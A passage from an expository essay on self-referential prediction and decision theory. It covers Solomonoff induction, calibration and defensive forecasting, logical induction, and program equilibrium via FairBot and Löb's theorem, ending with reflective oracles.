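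Putnam thought scientists already had a better method. They keep a list of the hypotheses people have proposed and use the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the right hypothesis, the scientists will eventually adopt it and never drop it. Sterkenburg replies that this method doesn't specify where the hypotheses come from. If a program supplies them, Bob can run that program and produce a pattern that isn't on the list. If people supply them, a forecaster who uses probabilities can take suggestions from people too.

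Alice might instead combine every computable predictor, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. She gives each predictor a starting weight and forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities. After each light, she multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to that light, then rescales the weights. Suppose the daily penalty is −log₂ of the probability given to the light that appears, so the penalty for a forecast of one half is always 1. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains that Alice's total penalty can never exceed a given predictor's by more than −log₂ of that predictor's starting weight. If the weight was 1/1024, her total is at most 10 higher than that predictor's, however long they both forecast.

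Putnam's argument shows that no program can combine exactly the predictors that always give an answer. To do so, Alice would have to know which programs those are. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by admitting programs that may never finish answering. Sterkenburg argues that the diagonal argument still applies to the resulting forecasts.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that the pattern that defeats Alice need not be complicated. The paper measures a pattern's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Bob's program is Alice's program plus a few fixed lines that reverse her answer, so his pattern is at most slightly more complex than she is. In the alternating example, his pattern is probably simpler than she is.

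A program that can learn every pattern up to a given complexity must therefore be roughly that complex itself. Suppose Alice were only a thousand bits long but could learn every pattern produced by programs of up to a million bits. The Bob built from her would be only slightly longer, so he would be among the programs she can supposedly learn, yet she would be wrong about him every day.

Legg also shows that a program only slightly longer than a million bits could learn these patterns if it were given the number of programs of up to a million bits that produce lights forever. Alice runs all the programs of up to that length side by side until that many have produced enough lights, then predicts with one that has matched Bob so far. Eventually only programs that produce the right pattern are left. No program can compute this number for every length, because Alice could then include that short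 program instead of the number and be far simpler than the patterns she learned, which is impossible. Legg adds that beyond a moderate complexity, Gödel's theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors.

If Alice names a light at random, Bob can estimate which one she is less likely to name and show that one. Legg concludes that she will then be right at most about half the time. This is still much better than never being right, and it suggests giving Alice an easier goal than naming the right light every day.

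### What calibration requires

Weather forecasters give probabilities rather than just saying whether it will rain. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) uses the example "the precipitation probability for Denver today is 30 percent". If it rains on most days with a 30% forecast, those forecasts are too low.

Forecasts are calibrated if events given probability *p* happen in about a fraction *p* of cases. Here Alice forecasts for ten days whether Bob will act:

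| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Bob acts? | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Bob acts on one of the five days when Alice forecasts 20% and on three of the five when she forecasts 60%, so she is perfectly calibrated, though ten days are far too few to tell skill from luck. She would also have been calibrated if she had said 40% every day, because he acts on four of the ten days.

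We have to check each forecast separately, because the overall average is too easy to get right. Suppose Alice alternates between forecasting a 100% and a 0% chance that Bob will act, and Bob always does the opposite. Her average forecast is 50% and he acts on half the days, even though every forecast is as wrong as possible.

Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability must be certain that her forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. He also pointed out that if it has rained on half the days she gave a 30% chance of rain, she can't correct her later forecasts for this without breaking those laws. Dawid doubted that any forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. So while Löb's theorem limits how far Alice can trust her own proofs, the laws of probability require her to trust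 her calibration completely, even though some Bobs would make her forecasts miscalibrated.

In Oakes's proof, the chance of rain depends on the forecast, and this dependence has no fixed point, meaning that no forecast equals the chance of rain it produces. On the days when the forecaster says 30%, for example, it rains with some other frequency.

Dawid's simpler example, also from 1985, is the Bob from earlier, who acts only if the forecast is below 50%. Alice's forecasts for him are off by at least 50 percentage points every day, too low when she gives less than 50% and too high otherwise. The same happens to any forecaster whose number Bob can know in advance.

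### Hiding the last digit

Alice can prevent this by choosing her forecast partly at random. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature can always find data for which a forecaster who can't randomize does badly, but a forecaster who can randomize can bring her probabilities as close as she likes to the frequencies that occur, whatever data Nature picks. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual opponent in this game, who sees everything the forecaster does except her random draws. He can know her program and all her past forecasts, but he has to decide whether to act before he sees today's forecast.

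Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to forecast a 49.5% or a 50.5% chance that Bob will act. Bob wants to act on exactly the days when she says 49.5%, but he doesn't know which days those are. He can only decide how often to act, so in the long run he will act about equally often after each forecast. If he acts on half the days, both forecasts are within half a percentage point of the true frequency.

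He might act on 80% of days instead, and then both forecasts would be far too low, so Alice also has to learn from her record. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a procedure for this. Alice divides the scale into small ranges, such as 49% to 50% and 50% to 51%, and uses only the midpoints as forecasts. If the record for some midpoint falls within its range, or she has never used it, she forecasts that midpoint.

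If every record is out of range, each midpoint has been either too low or too high. The lowest must have been too low, because its range starts at 0%, and the highest must have been too high, because its range ends at 100%. So there must be two neighbouring midpoints where Bob has acted too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Alice chooses between these two at random.

Suppose the neighbours are 49.5% and 50.5%, which meet at 50%. Alice has said 49.5% on 40 days and Bob acted on 30 of them, 10 more than half. She has said 50.5% on 60 days and he acted on 25 of them, 5 fewer than half. Call these errors *E* = 10 and *D* = 5. Under Foster's rule, she next says 49.5% with probability *D*/(*D* + *E*) = 1/3 and 50.5% with probability 2/3. We can track the sum *E*² + *D*², which is now 125.

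| | She draws 49.5% (chance 1/3) | She draws 50.5% (chance 2/3) | Average of *E*² + *D*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob acts | *E* = 10.5, *D* = 5 | *E* = 10, *D* = 4.5 | 125.25 |
| Bob does nothing | *E* = 9.5, *D* = 5 | *E* = 10, *D* = 5.5 | 125.25 |

Bob's choice makes no difference on average. Either choice makes one error worse and the other better, depending on the draw, and Alice has picked the odds so that these effects cancel. This leaves *E*² + *D*² growing by only 0.25 a day on average. If Alice and Bob spend 10,000 days around one half, the sum averages about 2,500 at most, which means errors of around 50 days, or half a percent of the total. The errors grow like the square root of the number of days, so as a share of all days they shrink towards zero. Gupta and Ramdas prove that in general no randomized method makes this share shrink at a faster rate.

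Foster remarks that the randomization "only hides the last digit of the forecast". Alice can tell Bob that today's number will be very close to 50%, but she must not reveal which side of 50% it is on until he has acted. If she publishes "49.5%" in the morning and Bob reads it before noon, he can act on it, and her randomizing achieves nothing. The method works when she seals the forecast until noon, or when Bob predicts it by running a copy of her program that doesn't share her coin.

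### A gambler who can't see the last digit either

If Alice has to publish the exact number, she can still pass a slightly weaker test. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) adds a gambler who bets against her forecasts. Each day he can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if Bob acts, at a price equal to her forecast. If Bob has acted on half the days when she said 30%, the gambler can make money by buying whenever she says 30% again. Her forecasts fail the test if he starts with limited money and grows rich without ever risking debt.

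Suppose the gambler has to announce his plan for the day before Alice names a price. His plan is a function *S*(*p*), the number of tickets he will buy at price *p*, with a negative number if he will sell. If Bob's action is *y*, which is 1 if he acts and 0 if he doesn't, the gambler gains

*S*(*p*) × (*y* − *p*).

Vovk and colleagues require *S* to be continuous, so the bet never jumps as the price changes. Alice can then choose her forecast as follows.

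1. If *S*(*p*) = 0 for some price, she names that price, and the gambler doesn't bet.
2. If he would buy at every price, she says 100%. He pays $1 for tickets that pay $1 at most.
3. If he would sell at every price, she says 0%. He gets nothing for tickets that might cost him $1 each.

These cases cover every possibility, again by the intermediate value theorem. The gambler never makes any money, and we have assumed nothing about Bob, who can read the forecast to its last digit and react however he likes. The argument does require the gambler's bets to vary continuously with the forecast, whereas a correct single forecast was certain to exist only if Bob's reaction did.

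To get calibration from this, we let the gambler divide his money among many small strategies, each of which buys or sells only when the forecast is close to a certain value. If none of them makes him rich, Bob has acted on about 30% of the days when the forecast was near 30%, and the same holds for every other value that Alice uses often.

Vovk and colleagues simplify the resulting method into a rule that a short program can implement. To test a possible forecast *p*, Alice adds up her past errors, giving more weight to those from forecasts close to *p*. If Bob acted more often than she forecast on those occasions, she tries a higher number, and if he acted less often, a lower one, until the weighted errors add up to zero. They ran this rule on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. During the coin tosses, its forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard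 method that estimates the probability from the overall frequency. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. They started to rise when the ones began but paused near 50%, the level that would have fit a return to coin tosses.

Dawid's Bob can't make this forecaster fail the gambler's test. Her forecasts approach 50%, and he still acts every time they are slightly below it and never when they are at or slightly above it. But a gambler with a continuous plan has to treat 49.999% and 50.001% almost alike, and Bob acts on about half of those days overall. According to Vovk and colleagues, an observer who can measure the forecasts only to a finite precision won't detect the fault.

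Someone who reads every digit of the forecast would detect it easily. He could buy a ticket whenever the forecast was below one half and sell one otherwise, and he would make about 50 cents every day. His plan jumps at one half, as Bob's reaction does, so the theorem excludes him.

This method is closely related to the coin-tossing one. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) shows that we can get the randomized method by blurring an abrupt gambler's bets until they are continuous. He also shows that the forecaster never has to randomize among more forecasts than there are possible outcomes, so two forecasts are enough for two outcomes, as in the example with 49.5% and 50.5%. Gupta and Ramdas use a third method, which avoids randomness by having the forecaster give a narrow interval instead of a single number.

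### Statements about one's own probabilities

Gamblers can also test beliefs about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that prices tickets between $0 and $1, each paying $1 if a particular mathematical statement turns out to be true. The program updates its prices daily as it finds more proofs, and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Each trader's bets must vary continuously with the prices, as the gambler's must.

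Some of these statements can be about the program's own prices, such as a daily statement that amounts to "Today's price for this ticket is below 50 cents". If the program sets the price at 40 cents, the statement is true and the ticket was too cheap. If it sets the price at 60 cents, the statement is false and the ticket was too expensive. The statement in effect plays the role of Bob in Dawid's example, and the price plays the role of the forecast.

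Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 50 cents as the days go on. If it were 45 cents or less again and again, a trader could buy the ticket on those days and wait for someone to finish the computation that shows what the price had been. The ticket would pay $1 every time. If the price were 55 cents or more again and again, a trader could profit by selling. The same reasoning applies to any gap from 50 cents, however small, so the gap must shrink to zero. With a threshold of 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents.

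The program also has a form of self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the long run, if it conditions on its own price for a statement being above 90 cents on some later day, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90%. The proof assumes that the 90-cent cutoff is slightly blurred. So self-trust expressed in credences can do better than self-trust expressed in proofs, which Löb's theorem limits. The program is computable but much too slow to use, and the theorem doesn't establish how long this trust takes to develop.

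Paul Christiano and colleagues had worked out a related scheme in 2013, and a post called *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* announced it. It has no days or traders, and describes a single assignment of probabilities to all the statements of a language, including statements about those probabilities. Its main principle is that if the probability of a statement lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does:

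if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

The post's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Suppose Alice has probabilities of this kind.

1. If her probability for the sentence is below 30%, the principle makes her certain that it is below 30%. That is what the sentence says, so her probability for it should be 100%.
2. If her probability is above 30%, she is certain that it is above 30%. That contradicts the sentence, so her probability for it should be 0%.
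3. The only possibility left is exactly 30%.

Anyone who knows that Alice's probability is exactly 30% can see that the sentence is false, since 30% is not less than 30%. Alice can't see this, because the principle never makes her certain of the exact value. She is sure that her probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is below 30%, which matches the probability she gives the sentence. The worker whose boss promoted her only if her credence was below one half ran into trouble when she knew that credence exactly. Christiano's scheme limits self-knowledge just enough to avoid this problem.

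One commenter on the post had hoped for exact statements but thought the limitation was minor, noting that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either. Others found more substantial problems. The proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but not how to compute one. According to the post, nobody had yet shown that the scheme lets an agent trust a successor.

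Another commenter described an agent that satisfies the principle and still chooses badly. Let *G* be the sentence "I give *G* a probability below 10%", so the agent gives it exactly 10%. Option A pays 10 unless *G* is true, and option B always pays 5. A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should take it. But the scheme also allows an agent that is certain it will take B and thinks *G* would probably be true if it took A. This agent takes B, and because it never takes A, it never tests its strange belief about A. Approximate self-knowledge seems to protect Alice from paradox, but she needs something more to make decisions using her probabilities.

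### What a forecast of one half is worth

We might object that all these methods lead Alice to say "about 50%" every day when she faces Dawid's Bob. That doesn't tell anyone what he will do, and she could have said it without any theory.

The objection is right that calibration alone doesn't show knowledge. A forecaster who said 50% every day about Bob's alternating lights would be perfectly calibrated but would have missed the pattern. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that we shouldn't judge experts by calibration, since a forecaster can always make her calibration error as small as she likes. They recommend the Brier score, which also penalizes a forecaster for failing to separate days with different outcomes. In the ten-day record, Alice's average Brier penalty was 0.20. If she had said 40% every day, she would have been just as well calibrated, but her penalty would have been 0.24.

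If Dawid's Bob reads Alice's forecast of whether he will act, she can do no better than to say 50%. If she says less than 50%, he acts, and her Brier penalty is more than 0.25. If she says 50% or more, he does nothing, and her penalty is at least 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% would give her a penalty of 1. A bystander who sees her forecast first can predict Bob perfectly, but Alice can't put that prediction into the number Bob reads.

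Alice's answer is also informative, because she would change it if Bob changed. Suppose he began to act every day regardless of her forecast. If she used Foster's procedure with 100 ranges, starting from a clean record, she would give each of the 99 lower forecasts at most once and say 99.5% on all other days. When she keeps saying 50%, her record is evidence that Bob acts about half the time after such forecasts.

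Other people can rely on these forecasts. Suppose a shopkeeper loses $100 whenever Bob acts, and can insure against that loss each morning for $30. He insures whenever the forecast is above 30%. Over 100 days with forecasts near 50%, he pays $3,000 and avoids losses of about $5,000. Bob's perversity doesn't hurt the shopkeeper, who insures whether the forecast is 49.999% or 50.001%.

If the insurance costs $50, the shopkeeper's rule is to insure when the forecast is at least 50%, so the forecast's last digit can now decide whether he insures. If Bob reads the exact forecast, he acts only on the days when the shopkeeper is uninsured. The shopkeeper pays $50 for insurance he doesn't need on about half the days and loses $100 on the rest, an average loss of $75 a day. He would do better to ignore Alice and insure every day for $50. But if Alice randomizes her forecast and Bob can't see her draw,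 Bob acts about as often on insured days as on uninsured ones, and following her forecasts costs the shopkeeper about $50 a day, the same as insuring every day.

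## Games between players who read each other

So far Bob has read predictions and reacted to them, while Alice has only tried to predict him correctly. In many games each player does both. The simplest is matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each put down a coin showing heads or tails. Alice wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins a dollar from her if they differ.

Suppose that both players are programs that never toss a coin, and that each can read the other's text. Each wants to predict the other's move and make the best reply to it. Alice's best reply is to show the same side as Bob, and his is to show the opposite side to hers. If both predicted correctly and replied best, Alice's coin *A* and Bob's coin *B* would have to satisfy

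*A* = *B* and *B* = not-*A*.

These give *A* = not-*A*, the equation Alice could not satisfy when she had to feed her prediction to the box. Whichever sides the coins show, the loser would have won by turning over their coin, so they either predicted wrongly or replied badly.

Alice might try to predict Bob by running a copy of him on her own text. But if Bob uses the same method, the copy runs a copy of Alice, which runs another copy of Bob, and so on. No copy ever finishes, because each is waiting for the one inside it. This can happen without a conflict of interest, as when two friends each wait to find out which café the other will choose. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) shows that two programs that simulate each other compute forever, even in a game where both could do well.

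### Holmes and Moriarty

Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 work on economic forecasting already contained a version of matching pennies. Professor Moriarty is pursuing Sherlock Holmes, who is on a train to Dover. If Holmes stays on until Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there. Holmes foresees this and decides to get off at an intermediate station. But Moriarty can foresee that too, which gives Holmes a reason to go on to Dover. Moriarty is in Alice's position because he wants to choose the same station as Holmes, who is in Bob's position.

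Morgenstern wrote in a later essay that this chain of guesses "can never be broken by an act of knowledge" (quoted in Uneasy Money, *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium*, 2017). Only an arbitrary decision could end it, and the other player would have to foresee that decision too. He concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are incompatible.

This conclusion seems too broad. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to keep to the same side, say the left. If each expects the other to keep left, both predictions are correct and neither driver has a reason to change. Foresight causes trouble only when someone gains by making a prediction false, as Holmes does. Morgenstern also assumed that a player with unlimited foresight would foresee an arbitrary decision. That assumption is doubtful if Holmes decides by tossing a coin.

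### Looking for a perfectly rational program

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, asks what it would take for a program to be a perfectly rational player. He suggests that players modelled as programs could exchange their code numbers before the game, in a passage quoted in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). He also demands that a rational player be able to exploit opponents who play badly. Otherwise she is like a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that she played correctly and would have won if her opponents had done the same.

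Binmore argued that no program can meet this standard, and matching pennies shows why. Suppose that Alice always puts down a coin, whatever program she faces. We can then build a contrary Bob from her, as before, and he wins. But this Bob can be beaten. He contains a fixed copy of Alice, so he shows the same side to every opponent, and another program could match him by running him.

This argument assumes that Alice always answers. If she may stay silent, the result depends on how the rules treat a player who never puts down a coin. Suppose silence counts as heads for both players. Alice can then win every game by running Bob on her own text and showing whatever he shows. If he answers, the coins match, and if he never answers, she doesn't either, so both count as heads. If Bob runs her to contradict her, he starts the endless regress, so neither answers and she still wins.

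If Bob's silence counts as tails and Alice's as heads, Bob has the perfect program instead. It runs Alice and shows the opposite of what she shows. So under either rule, only the player who wins when both are silent can play perfectly. But as we saw earlier, no program could enforce such a rule in general.

Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved impossibility results of this kind. He assumes that the players are Turing machines and that each receives all the relevant information before the game. Under these assumptions, no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. Anderlini extends the result to the case where all the machines are economic optimizers, so it does not depend on an opponent designed only to make the other player fail. He traces the difficulty to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is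 rational. In matching pennies, too, Bob has an ordinary reason to contradict Alice, since that is how he wins.

Canning (1992) showed in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* that, within a natural class of solvable games, a program can play rationally against opponents who also use rational algorithms. He assumes that the players' algorithms are common knowledge, so each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The outcome of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own move. Programs can also play rationally in many other classes of games and opponents, but each class requires its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational in all of them.

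A player that predicts its opponent by running it is always right about programs that finish without running another player, but it never reaches an answer against a copy of itself. We could replace this method with one that handles copies, but the new method would have its own exceptions.

In a repeated game, Alice may be unable to play best against Bob even if she knows his program, as Nachbar and Zame show in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*. If Bob is a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory, some machine of the same kind plays best against him, though finding it may take a more powerful computer. But if he can be any program, there may be no program that plays best against him, because Alice's best move today can depend on what he would do over an endless future, and she can't always work that out from his code.

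Therefore, no program plays best against all programs in every game, though some play best against restricted classes. In some games, one move is best whatever the opponent does, so a program that always makes it needs no predictions. But when players can read each other, that program can still do badly, because the opponent can choose its move based on what it reads.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

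The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and Howard gives them these points, with Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets one more point by defecting. The same is true for him, so if both follow this reasoning they get one point each, although they could have had two each by cooperating. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that fully rational players would cooperate, because each knows that the other will reason the same way and make the same choice, so they can only get two points each or one point each. The usual objection is that Alice's choice doesn't cause Bob's, so whatever he has chosen, she would still do better to defect.

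If Bob reads Alice's program, however, her program affects what he does. Howard imagines a tournament in which each program reads its opponent's text before every game. He enters a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The program can contain a description of itself by the same trick that gave Bob his own text. Howard prints a working version in BASIC.

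Suppose five copies of the copy-matching program and five programs that always defect all play one another once. Each defector gets one point from each of its nine games, or 9 in total. Each copy-matching program gets two points from each game against the other four copies and one from each game against the five defectors, or 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13.

The copy-matching program avoids the regress because it compares its opponent's text with its own instead of running the opponent. If the texts are the same, both programs will do the same thing, so if one cooperates, the other will too. Reading the opponent makes prediction easy here, whereas in matching pennies it meant that the players could not both succeed.

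R. Preston McAfee had found the same program independently in an unpublished paper of 1984. Tennenholtz (2004) later named the general idea in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two copy-matching programs form a program equilibrium because if Alice submits anything else, Bob's program finds a difference and defects, and she gets at most one point instead of two.

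Tennenholtz extends the method to any game with finitely many players and moves. Everyone submits the same program, which assigns each player a strategy. If one player's program text differs, the others' programs punish that player by holding their score down as much as possible. Programs can then achieve any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the score they would get under punishment.

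This allows some lopsided bargains. Suppose the text has Alice always cooperate and Bob cooperate with probability 3/4. She gets 1.5 points on average and he gets 2.25. Since a player under punishment gets at most one point, neither gains by submitting another program. In matching pennies the method achieves nothing, because any bargain that gave Alice more than an even chance of winning would give Bob less than he could get by tossing his coin.

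Copy-matching programs are also brittle. Howard notes that adding a few spaces to one line of the program produces a new type. Each type cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other, although they differ only in spacing. He suggests that a program could compare only the part of the text that plays the prisoner's dilemma, or that two different programs could each contain a description of the other. But then somebody has to decide beforehand which texts are acceptable.

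A program with a faster computer does not need a list. In another of Howard's examples, Alice always has time to run Bob to the end, and then makes the same move he will. Bob gets two points if he cooperates and one if he defects, so he does better by cooperating, even though defecting would be better against any fixed move. As before, a player with more time can predict this Alice, and Howard concludes that no program is better than all the others.

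### Cooperating with a proof

Ideally, Alice's program would cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with her. But if Bob's program follows the same rule, the rule doesn't determine what they do, because "Alice cooperates if and only if Bob does" is true both when they cooperate and when they defect. These equations therefore have two solutions, whereas the equations for matching pennies had none. If the players ran each other's programs, neither would ever reach a solution.

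Barasz and colleagues replace "if Bob cooperates" with "if I can prove that Bob cooperates". They call the resulting program FairBot.

```
program FairBot:
    c = the statement "my opponent cooperates with FairBot"
    if ordinary arithmetic proves c: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

We can start by ignoring how long the search for a proof takes. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues do this by giving the programs an oracle that tells them whether a proof exists.

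As long as arithmetic is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot. It cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it never gets zero points.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both FairBots, perhaps written by different people in different languages. Let *A* be the statement that Alice cooperates with Bob, and *B* the statement that Bob cooperates with Alice. As before, □*P* means that *P* has a proof, but here the proof is in ordinary arithmetic.

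| Line | Arithmetic proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □*B* → *A* | Alice's program |
| 2 | □*A* → *B* | Bob's program |
| 3 | □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*) | a proof of both gives a proof of each |
| 4 | □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*) | lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | *A* and *B* | Löb's theorem, from line 4 |

Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P*". Arithmetic therefore proves that both cooperate. Alice and Bob each find the proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

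By Löb's theorem, both programs make the move they are written to make on finding a proof, even if the other consistent outcome is better. Suppose each program instead defected if it could prove that its opponent would defect, and otherwise cooperated. The same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", would then prove that both defect.

FairBot is more robust than the copy-matching program because the derivation uses only lines 1 and 2, which describe what the programs do. Extra spaces or a different programming language make no difference as long as arithmetic can prove those lines. The two programs will cooperate even with different axioms if both can prove everything some common system proves, that system can prove that they can, and Löb's theorem holds for it. For example, one FairBot could use ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, and the other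 could use arithmetic plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. Although these axioms contradict each other, the programs would still cooperate because they share ordinary arithmetic.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it two points when defecting would earn three. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They argue that we could describe a cold virus as "cooperating" with us by not making us sicker, but nobody thinks we should repay it by infecting our friends. They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

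The following table gives the points that the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Copy-matching | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy-matching | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

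PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent here, but it needs its second test to do so. Suppose a program of this kind considered only what it could prove about how its opponent would treat it. If it cooperated with FairBot, it could prove that FairBot would cooperate in return. It could prove the same about the unconditional cooperator, so it could not tell the two apart and would have to cooperate with both.

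### Where the proofs run out

A real FairBot has no oracle, so it must search for its proof. If it searches without a limit, it will eventually find the proof that another FairBot cooperates. But against an unconditional defector, it will search forever and never defect. It therefore needs a limit, such as checking every proof of up to *N* characters.

Barasz and colleagues state that two FairBots with limits still cooperate if *N* is large enough, because versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of limited length. They don't work out how large *N* must be. If it is too small, both searches fail and both programs defect. If it is large, an exhaustive search is infeasible. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, and a 50-character proof would be very short. Barasz and colleagues concede that the computations might be intractably long.

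A FairBot's safety also depends on its axioms. A FairBot whose axioms imply that arithmetic is inconsistent can cooperate with other FairBots, but it is not safe. If Bob cooperates if and only if arithmetic is inconsistent, this FairBot can prove that Bob will cooperate, so it cooperates. But arithmetic is consistent, so Bob defects and gets three points, while the FairBot gets none.

PrudentBot uses ordinary arithmetic to prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, but it needs a stronger set of axioms to prove that the opponent will defect against the unconditional defector. For this second test it uses stage 1 of the hierarchy described earlier, which adds the axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects against the unconditional defector because arithmetic doesn't prove that the defector cooperates. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove that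 too, so PrudentBot has to assume consistency to prove that FairBot defects. If PrudentBot used ordinary arithmetic for both tests, it couldn't cooperate even with a copy of itself.

Some opponents will cooperate even though FairBot can't prove they will. Suppose Bob cooperates if and only if arithmetic is consistent. He does cooperate, but arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so FairBot finds no proof and defects, which hurts only Bob. Now suppose Bob also requires a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that FairBot will cooperate with him. FairBot still can't prove that he will cooperate, so it defects. Bob therefore finds no proof that FairBot will cooperate, and he defects too. Each gets one point, although each would have cooperated if it had found a proof that the other would.

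A FairBot that reasoned at stage 1 could cooperate with this Bob, but other Bobs impose conditions that only higher stages can prove. Barasz and colleagues describe an endless series of such Bobs. They claim, without printing the proof, that any program of the same general kind as FairBot and PrudentBot that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to reach mutual cooperation with any Bob far enough along the series.

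No program can score as well as possible against every opponent, even if each opponent is easy to predict. This holds even in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the best reply, because for any program we choose, there is a Bob who cooperates with every program except that one. Such a Bob has to recognize a particular text, but restricting the players to programs like FairBot doesn't solve the problem. If two such programs ever behave differently, some third program of the same kind will cooperate with the first and defect against the second. Barasz and colleagues describe one called TrollBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot wouldn't, so TrollBot defects against it. They think nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have not found a way to make "in practice" precise enough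 to define a best program.

Proofs also don't determine which bargain players aim for. Suppose Alice will play her part in a bargain that gives each player two points if she can prove that Bob will play his. Bob will play his part in a different bargain, which gives him 2.25 points and her 1.5, if he can prove that she will play hers. Neither finds a proof, so both defect and get one point each, although each would have preferred the other's bargain.

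## How randomness lets players predict each other

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob can't both predict each other's coins if neither acts at random, even with a more powerful computer. An oracle for the halting problem doesn't help either, because it works only on ordinary programs, and Bob isn't an ordinary program if he uses the oracle too.

We could give Alice a stronger oracle that also covers programs using the weaker one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the resulting hierarchy, in which machines at each level can answer questions about lower levels but not about their own. Alice can predict Bob only if her level is higher than his, so the two cannot predict each other.

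*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces the ladder with a single oracle that answers questions about programs that use it. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random.

### What a reflective oracle answers

Each question names a program and a number *p*, and asks: "Is the probability that this program shows red greater than *p*?" The program may toss coins and consult the oracle, so it may show red on some runs and green on others. If it always shows one or the other, the oracle must follow these rules:

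| Program's chance of red | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above *p* | yes |
| Below *p* | no |
| Exactly *p* | either, possibly at random |

An oracle that obeys the rules for every such program is called reflective. Suppose a contrary Bob obtains his own text and asks the oracle, "Is the probability that I show red greater than one half?" He shows green if the answer is yes and red if it is no. Let *y* be the chance that the oracle answers yes, so Bob's chance of showing red is 1 − *y*.

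1. If his chance of red is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then he never shows red, which is a contradiction.
2. If his chance of red is below one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then he always shows red, which is also a contradiction.
3. So his chance of red is exactly one half, and the oracle answers yes half the time.

The oracle can give either answer when the chance is exactly one half, so its answers always follow its rules. If Bob asks about 0.3 instead of one half, his chance of red is 30% by the same reasoning.

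Bob can never confirm his exact probability and react to it, because the oracle may answer "yes" both when the chance is above *p* and when it equals *p*. He can get close by asking whether it is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to a range about a thousandth wide. Christiano's earlier scheme for self-referential probabilities had a similar safeguard, since it made Alice certain only of approximate values.

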